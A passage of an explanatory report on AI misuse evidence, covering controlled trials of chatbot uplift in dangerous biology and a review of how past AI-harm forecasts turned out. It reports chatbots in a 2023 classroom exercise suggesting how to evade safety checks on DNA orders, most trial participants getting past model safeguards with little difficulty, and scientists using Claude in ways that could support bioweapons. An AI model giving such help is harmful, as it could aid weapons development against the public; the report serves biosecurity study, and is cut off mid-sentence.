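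Five large failures in a week can happen by chance, even though they feel like a pattern. If large failures happen independently and average one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about one in six. The true rate depends on what counts as a large failure, which people tend to decide after they notice the cluster.

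Officials attributed most of the disruption to technical problems, as Skinner notes, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage. Organisations have been rushing to fix security flaws that AI has found, and a hurried fix can bring down a system. The US director of national intelligence blamed the outage on such repairs.

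## Controlled trials of AI help with dangerous biology

Researchers can test an AI hacker by letting it attack a simulated network on its own, because the whole attack happens on computers. But making a virus is physical work, and a chatbot can only advise the person who has to keep cells alive, measure tiny volumes of liquid and notice when a flask has gone wrong. The fear that chatbots will help amateurs build biological weapons is therefore about uplift, meaning how much a chatbot improves what a person can do. The best way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to use either a chatbot or only a search engine. Researchers began with attack plans and exam questions, and only recently moved to the wet lab, where people handle real biological material.

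### Planning on paper

In an early and much-cited classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, students without scientific training had an hour to ask chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots named candidate viruses, pointed to the general method for making them and suggested how to avoid safety checks on orders.

The exercise had no control group using a search engine, and nobody tested whether a beginner could act on the answers. It showed that chatbots in 2023 would discuss the subject, which is better evidence about their safeguards than about uplift.

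Two trials in early 2024 added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. In one, RAND asked 36 people, in teams, to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even the teams with chatbots produced plans so flawed that they were very unlikely to work. The chatbots were public versions that often refused to help, so the trial tested the models and their safeguards together.

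OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, 50 with doctorates in biology and 50 students. It used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Neither trial found a statistically significant effect, which could mean that the chatbots gave no help or that the trials were too small to detect the help they gave. OpenAI's trial had only about 25 experts in each of its two groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The results were good evidence against the idea that the chatbots of that time could turn anyone into a competent attacker, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

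### Outscoring the virologists

In 2025 attention moved to a benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It tests practical troubleshooting of laboratory work, the kind of help a beginner would want from an experienced colleague. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though they answered questions from their own specialities.

The absolute scores were lower than this comparison suggests. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. According to the benchmark's creators, o3 got about 44% of the questions right and the virologists averaged 22%, so a model could outscore nearly every expert and still give wrong advice more often than right.

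The result removed one source of reassurance. Companies had been able to help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. A low score is reassuring because a model that doesn't know the answer can't pass it on, but a high score doesn't show whether a beginner would ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one.

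### A fourfold gain on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems. ("In silico" means on a computer, and dual-use knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons.) Participants with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

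This is the largest uplift in any of the public trials. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the accuracy as about 5% without the models and 17% with them, which means the beginners still got most of the questions wrong even with AI. The ratio of those figures is only 3.4, so the 4.16 probably includes a statistical adjustment.

All-or-nothing marking also enlarges the ratio. Suppose a question lists five statements, and someone judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is $q^5$:

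$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05, \qquad 0.70^5 \approx 0.17$$

An improvement from 55% to 70% on single statements would thus be enough to raise the score from 5% to 17%. The first is a 1.3-fold increase and the second is 3.4-fold, and which better measures uplift depends on the real task. If one mistake ruins an experiment, the larger ratio is the better measure.

The study also had fewer participants than the number of questions might suggest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions from six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between sessions with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. Only these 47 were randomly assigned to work either with or without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, while the beginners had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest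 tasks. The comparison with experts therefore doesn't show that the beginners had become as capable as virologists.

Zhang and colleagues included the third group that Vaccaro and colleagues wanted, the AI working alone. It often did better than the beginners it was supposed to help. Many participants would have scored higher by pasting in the question and copying the answer, so their own judgement lowered their scores. Copying is enough only when the task is to produce an answer, and a person in a laboratory also has to act on it.

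Safeguards were supposed to make the models refuse dangerous requests, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, which may have helped them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most important trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Random assignment gave 76 of them the internet alone and 77 the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

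Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The research group Active Site, which organised the trial, told participants what to achieve, but they had to find their own instructions and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

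Hong and colleagues avoided several faults of the earlier studies. They registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups, so knowing who would get the models could not affect the training. The internet group had no access to AI, not even the summaries in search results.

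Success on the main measure meant completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

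By the main measure, AI gave no uplift, and the people who had it did very slightly worse. Only the third row of the table shows a statistically significant difference. That row excludes 25 people who stopped early or missed too many sessions, and it is one of several comparisons, some of which could be significant by chance. It still suggests that AI helped with the most teachable of the core tasks. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

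### Nine people who finished

Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers or outside forecasters had expected, and the main result depends almost entirely on them. Four of the nine were in the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and four or more would come from the AI group about three-quarters of the time, which explains the P value of 0.759. For the result to be significant, at least eight of the nine would have had to be in the AI group.

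Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio of that group's completion rate to the control group's would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, which would have suggested that AI helped a little.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would usually have been enough to detect that difference. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

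For the core tasks, the ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The planned difference, 40.4% against 18.8%, is a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside that interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect that its designers had hoped to detect. It did make a large absolute gain unlikely, because even a ratio of 2.62 would raise the share of beginners who finished from 6.6% to about 17%, far below the planned 40.4%.

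Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker than the planned one, but it uses far more information than the nine completions alone.

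In the computer-based study, the interval for Zhang's fourfold gain starts at 2.63, just above the upper limit of the laboratory interval. The tasks, participants and measures were different, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they are good evidence that, with 2025 models, a large gain on exam questions did not bring an equally large gain in laboratory work.

There were other signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at every step. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people get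 further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Participants who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, though some may have used them heavily because they were stuck.

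### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The result may have been weak because beginners could not carry out good advice, or because the models gave wrong advice. The difference matters because AI companies can improve the advice, but a beginner will still lack hands-on skill however good the model is.

To explain why the models didn't help novices in the lab, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, conducted the analysis jointly. It focused on the DNA task. In the first part of that task, which can be done entirely on a computer, participants have to work out which pieces from a collection fit together and which method will join them.

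In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Of those 56, only 12 (21%) went on to make the correct DNA. On those figures, choosing the right materials was easy, but most people failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

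Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on lab work. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to get them right.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% success rate is an upper estimate, because the people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful in the lab. With only 29 people, the true rate could be anywhere between about 25% and 60%. 17 of the 29 had a workable plan and still failed, so poor lab technique, bad luck or lack of time remained a serious obstacle.

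The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That would have doubled the success rate at this task, though these people would still have had to produce the virus. This rough calculation is a guess about people who never used the newer models, and only another trial could confirm it.

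SecureBio is not neutral, because its staff helped write both the VCT and Zhang's study, and its work is more important if the danger is real. But the recount does not depend on SecureBio's views, and Active Site's own finding that the models gave faulty sequences supports the same conclusion.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

These details bear on an older argument about **tacit knowledge**, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. Many sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism argue that a chatbot can recite a protocol but can't teach the manual skill needed to keep a culture free of contamination, or an experienced worker's sense that the cells look wrong.

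The sceptics can cite much of Active Site's trial. The models could already beat virologists at troubleshooting questions, yet almost nobody who used them finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach the skills for these tasks better than text, which would explain YouTube's popularity among participants. They also argue that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities because experts wrote the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know the right words, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong.

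A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT similarly found that working scientists used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, take the other side. They write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their complaint is that the term covers skills of very different difficulty:

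| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Handling liquids, working without contamination | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last of these is a real barrier for beginners, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which huge numbers of people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter a yearly competition in engineering living organisms.

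Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have a teacher beside them, a stocked laboratory and colleagues to ask, so the numbers are weaker evidence about somebody working alone and in secret. The 153 beginners in Active Site's trial had no teacher, and their results support Jia and colleagues on one important point. Growing cells was supposed to be a classic case of tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues concede that this challenges the usual assumption. But so many people failed the simple liquid-measuring exercise at the start that on the second day the organisers relaxed the rule for moving on to the next tasks.

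The disagreement is now about how often a real project would run into the harder problems, and whether AI can solve them. If a beginner eventually hits a failure that no manual describes, the barrier is high unless the chatbot can diagnose it. The VCT suggests that models can often diagnose such failures when an expert writes the question and includes the relevant details, but in a real laboratory someone has to work out which details are relevant.

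For the newer benchmark *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. (LAB-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues used, is an older set of exam questions.) The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but seldom picked the right next one, although with a one-sentence hint they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

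The test covers only 20 decisions, and each agent tried each one once. The criteria are based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent with a different but sensible idea could lose marks. Still, the effect of the hints is consistent with Active Site's trial. A model may be able to produce the answer, but somebody has to know which question to ask, and an expert is more likely to know than a beginner. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, on the grounds that tests based on tidy figures from published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Both benchmarks test judgement but not manual skill.

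### Help for people who are already experts

Companies have tested experts as well as beginners, mostly on written plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, describes a trial with 33 participants who had doctorates in biology. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with access to the model scored 0.64 on average, 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant. In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, experts planning the reconstruction of a virus did about twice as well with the model as without it.

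These results are a clear change from OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which experts gained less than one point out of 10. The size of the change is uncertain because the tasks and marking schemes differed. The graders did not consider even the best Mythos Preview plans fully workable. A plan that improves from poor to fairly good may still fail in the lab, as the plans of most beginners in Active Site's trial did.

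By September 2026, Anthropic had gone further, concluding in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's judgement that the models "could meaningfully help" does not contradict Active Site's null result. The models are more than a year newer than those in the trial, and the judgement draws on many kinds of evidence rather than a measured completion rate. Both findings could also be true if the models mostly help people through the early stages.

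Anthropic tested its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in an exercise with teams of experts, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria and the other involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports that earlier teams had written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

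Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times as fast. But the graders did not observe this comparison, so the estimate is only their opinion. A better model may also produce longer, more elaborate reports, which would take longer to reproduce even if the extra material isn't useful. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to Anthropic, the model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work that was only loosely relevant.

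Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement and agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's next threshold. He doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning before a model does cross it, and complains that nobody knows what score would have changed the company's mind. The second complaint is more serious, because without a threshold fixed beforehand, a company can describe almost any result as higher than the last but not yet high enough.

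### Scientists whom Anthropic blocked

In September 2026 Anthropic also published evidence from actual use. It had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's publication also covered cyberattacks and surveillance. Zimmermann's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic said no company had publicly shared such evidence about biological weapons before.

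Headlines described these cases less carefully than Anthropic did. The headline of Barmann (2026), *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, called them efforts "to Develop Biological Weapons", a much narrower category than research that could support a weapon. One case involved a foreign military laboratory working on a mosquito-borne virus. Armies have reason to study such viruses because they make soldiers ill, and vaccine research can look much like weapons research in a chat log.

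Anthropic could read the conversations, but it would have found it much harder to establish why the users asked, or whether Claude told them anything they could not have worked out themselves. The cases are therefore some evidence of prevalence, since trained people did bring worrying questions to a chatbot, but they are not evidence of uplift. A handful of cases that one company found among its users also can't show how often this happens elsewhere, particularly with open models.

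The users in question were scientists, and that makes the shortage of laboratory trials with trained people more uncomfortable.

### What no public trial has tested

Besides Active Site's trial, the main public wet-lab experiment is a pilot by Los Alamos National Laboratory, published in 2025. Ten beginners, some of them with AI, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The results leaned in favour of AI but were not significant, which is almost inevitable with ten people. If five had AI and five did not, a significant result would require a difference of at least four successes between the groups.

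No public trial seems to have compared how experts, or even people with some training, perform in a wet lab with and without AI. METR, one of whose researchers helped run Active Site's trial, explains that testing experts is harder than testing beginners because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge. Results from beginners may understate how much AI helps experts, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. They could also overstate it, since experts have less left to learn.

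No one has published a wet-lab trial with the models of 2026. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. METR counts four new leading models that came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker benchmark tests can be trusted in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of creating two benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), but it needed four people's full attention for more than a year.

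Even a repeat with better models would test only some of the steps toward a weapon. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and set the tasks as separate exercises. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain the materials without attracting attention, make the product of each stage work in the next, and then spread the result. The trial could therefore overstate how far a beginner would get.

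Other features of the trial could have made AI's effect look smaller than it is. The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined person could take a year. They worked alone and could not ask anyone for help. Two-fifths of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. The AI group also used general chatbots, not the specialised biology tools that have appeared since. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters most, and METR thinks we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them.

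## How earlier predictions turned out

Decisions about AI misuse depend on forecasts because nobody can test next year's models yet. Many older forecasts can now be checked because their dates have passed. A forecaster can be wrong about what a tool will be able to do, when it will do it, or how much harm will follow, and may get one of these right but not the others.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent prose. It withheld the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses that concerned the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The Gradient's *OpenAI* attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to media coverage,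 and the announcement doesn't contain it. OpenAI was more hesitant, writing that it was "not sure" that withholding the model "is the right decision today".

OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November. By then its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave text from a version half its size. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that the company could not be aware of every threat.

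OpenAI was therefore roughly right about GPT-2's capability but expected harm too soon. GPT-2 often needed several attempts to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described fires burning under water, so a spammer had little reason to prefer it to copied text. The mass-produced blogs that Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums appeared after ChatGPT's release, more than three years after GPT-2's. OpenAI correctly predicted in its November 2019 post that misuse would become more likely if such programs produced more reliable and coherent text.

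### The 2018 report on malicious use

A year before GPT-2, 26 researchers published a broader forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They expected AI to "alleviate the existing tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks". At the time, a fraudster could send one generic email to a million people or carefully research a single victim, but could not carefully research each of the million. The researchers also expected new attacks "through the use of speech synthesis for impersonation".

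Both predictions hold up well. In Heiding's experiment, individually targeted AI emails got as many clicks as the human experts' email. In 2019 an insurer reported what became the first famous voice-clone fraud, in which a British energy company lost about $243,000 to a caller who sounded like its parent company's chief executive. (As with most such cases, no recording settled whether the voice was synthetic.)

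The timing is harder to judge because the predicted window is so wide that events could easily fall within it. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* gives it as five to ten years, and the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* gives it as the next decade.

The university's summary also mentions a forecast of rapid growth in cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $2.7 billion in 2018 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but AI can't explain the first fourfold increase, to $10.3 billion in 2022, because criminals had little use for language models at that point. The rise in losses therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecast's reasoning was right.

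### "90% of online content"

*Facing reality?*, a 2022 report by the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, says that experts estimate that as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". Articles about deepfakes often report this as a prediction by Europol that 90% of online content will be AI-generated by then.

Europol cited Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes* for this figure rather than calculating it. The figure in the book seems to have covered only video and to have come from an executive whose company sells synthetic video. If so, one executive's guess about video came to be presented as an estimate by "experts" about all online content, and then as a police forecast.

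The year is almost over, and nobody has measured the AI-generated share of online content, partly because "online content" could mean pages, posts, videos or hours watched. The best-known figure for any part of it comes from the marketing company Graphite, which ran a sample of 65,000 English-language articles through detection software in 2025 and classed about half of the newly published ones as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and articles are only a small part of the internet, but the forecast of 90% was apparently far too high, even though it was right that the share would grow. The forecast also can't be used to estimate misuse, since most synthetic content is advertising copy and other filler.

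### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, at the start of a year with national elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the Forum said AI was making it worse. Many newspapers predicted large numbers of deepfakes.

For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a candidate's speech. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar with an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

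By this estimate, the marginal risk is low. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was a real attempt to keep people from voting, but a human impressionist could have recorded it. Meta similarly reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

WIRED could list only cases that somebody had noticed, so it would probably have missed a clone sent in a private message group. Neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor Meta measured the effect on votes. The Forum's ranking covered misinformation of every kind, so the lack of a deepfake flood doesn't refute it. The newspapers' narrower forecast was wrong about prevalence and harm, but right that the tools would work.

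### Two British assessments

On 24 January 2024, Britain's NCSC predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" over the next two years. British intelligence assessors use "almost certain" for a probability of 95% or more. The agency expected the change to come from improvements to existing methods, and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

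The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. It didn't publish how many involved AI, so the count supports the forecast of more attacks but doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The agency was right that criminals would mostly use AI to do familiar things faster. It also expected AI to lower the barrier for novices, but for malware at least, Hughes and colleagues found little sign of this on criminal forums even in mid-2026.

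The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared on 7 May 2025. It judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks are unlikely before 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Six months later, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which people still made a few important decisions, which fitted the forecast fairly well.

By December 2026, however, two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network without help in every completed run. The network had no defenders, but a forecaster who knew of this result would hardly have called the capability unlikely. The NCSC uses "unlikely" to mean a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so one such event happening is not a serious forecasting failure. Still, the NCSC expected the capability later than it arrived. Whether it was also wrong about real attacks depends on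 what counts as "advanced", because the attacks it saw that autumn were highly automated but used nothing new.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

In May 2024 Deloitte's Center for Financial Services wrote that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach US$40 billion" in the United States by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. Many articles present this as a forecast of AI-enabled fraud. The two figures imply a yearly growth factor of

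$$\left(\frac{40}{12.3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 1.34$$

and therefore about $22 billion for 2025. The FBI's count of AI-related losses for that year, $893 million, is only a twenty-fifth of this.

Under-reporting could account for some of the gap. Mistaken complaints aside, true AI-related losses of $22 billion would produce the FBI's figure if victims reported only 4% of them to the FBI as involving AI. That would happen if, for example, victims reported a fifth of their losses and mentioned AI for a fifth of the amount reported. Nobody has measured these shares, but they are not absurd, so the FBI's count doesn't rule out a figure of $22 billion.

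But the starting figure shows that the comparison is probably the wrong one. In 2023 all the internet crime reported to the FBI came to $12.5 billion. If Deloitte's $12.3 billion were AI-enabled fraud, AI would have been behind nearly every reported dollar within a year or so of ChatGPT's release. It makes more sense as a total for fraud of all kinds, and against the FBI's totals the projection looks quite different:

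| Year | Deloitte's implied path | All losses reported to the FBI | AI-related losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | Not counted |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion | Not counted |
| 2025 | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

On this reading, Deloitte's forecast was very close for 2024 and 6% too high for 2025. Reported losses would now have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027, faster than in either of the last two years. The forecast of total losses is respectable so far, but the claim that AI is the cause has not been tested. The popular version, which treats the entire sum as AI fraud, is a misreading.

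### What forecasters expected of the Active Site trial

Famous predictions are an untidy sample, and it is often unclear what would have counted as a miss. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids this by fixing the questions beforehand. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how it asked 77 people to predict Active Site's laboratory trial. They included 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The question was how many beginners would complete all three core tasks:

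| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% | – |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial was small, so the forecasters might simply have been unlucky. If the true completion rate with AI is $p$, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 people in that group finish is

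$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{77}{k} p^k (1-p)^{77-k}$$

If the true rate were 27%, the probability of a result this low would be about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280, so chance is unlikely to explain either miss. The 12% forecast for people without AI fits the results better, since five or fewer successes among 76 people would occur about 9% of the time at that rate. The typical forecaster predicted fairly well how beginners would do alone but misjudged how much a chatbot would add.

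Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst. That is right in absolute terms, although the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The virologists badly overestimated beginners in general, perhaps because they had forgotten what it was like to be one. But their forecasts were slightly better than the other groups' at predicting what AI would add, rather than how many people would finish, because the ratio of their two medians, 1.3, was the lowest and so the closest to the result.

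After learning the result, most forecasters lowered their estimates for a repeat of the trial with newer models. The new median was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a range that only five successes would fit in a group of 77 people. The original four successes are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, so they can't justify that much agreement. Forecasters who overestimated the first result may have overcorrected, especially as Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

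### A threshold that arrived five years early

In a study the institute ran a few months earlier, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Their median forecast was after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025.

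The error looks worse when models are compared with individual virologists. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median virologist, and that a version of Claude from October 2024 outscored three quarters of them. When the survey opened, models had been ahead of the typical expert for ten months, but most respondents thought models were more than five years away from matching the best team.

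The forecasters' error is understandable because SecureBio had not yet published any scores, so they had to guess both how capable the models were and how fast the models were improving. They also could not rely on virologists' experience. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken its test whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI soon did, so TIME's headline announced that today's AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely". The headline fairly summarized what the experts had said they would believe, but forecasters later gave a lower estimate. In Parry's survey, conducted after o3 had passed the threshold, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%,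 even though the slightly broader definition included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

The two panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. A question that begins "suppose AI could do this" can lead people to give a higher number, and a threshold may seem less alarming once AI has passed it without incident. Either effect would be a reason not to treat the fivefold increase as a measurement of risk.

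### Capability too late, harm too early?

These two studies suggest that people tend to predict capability too late and harm too early. Larger tests support the finding about capability, with some exceptions.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions on many subjects that the institute collected in 2022 from 169 superforecasters and experts. It covers the 38 questions that had been settled by 2025. These included questions about scores on three AI benchmarks and about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%. The superforecasters gave them 9.7% on average, and only 2.3% for the gold medal. The participants greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not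 underestimate technology in general.

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, who predicted year-end scores on five benchmarks:

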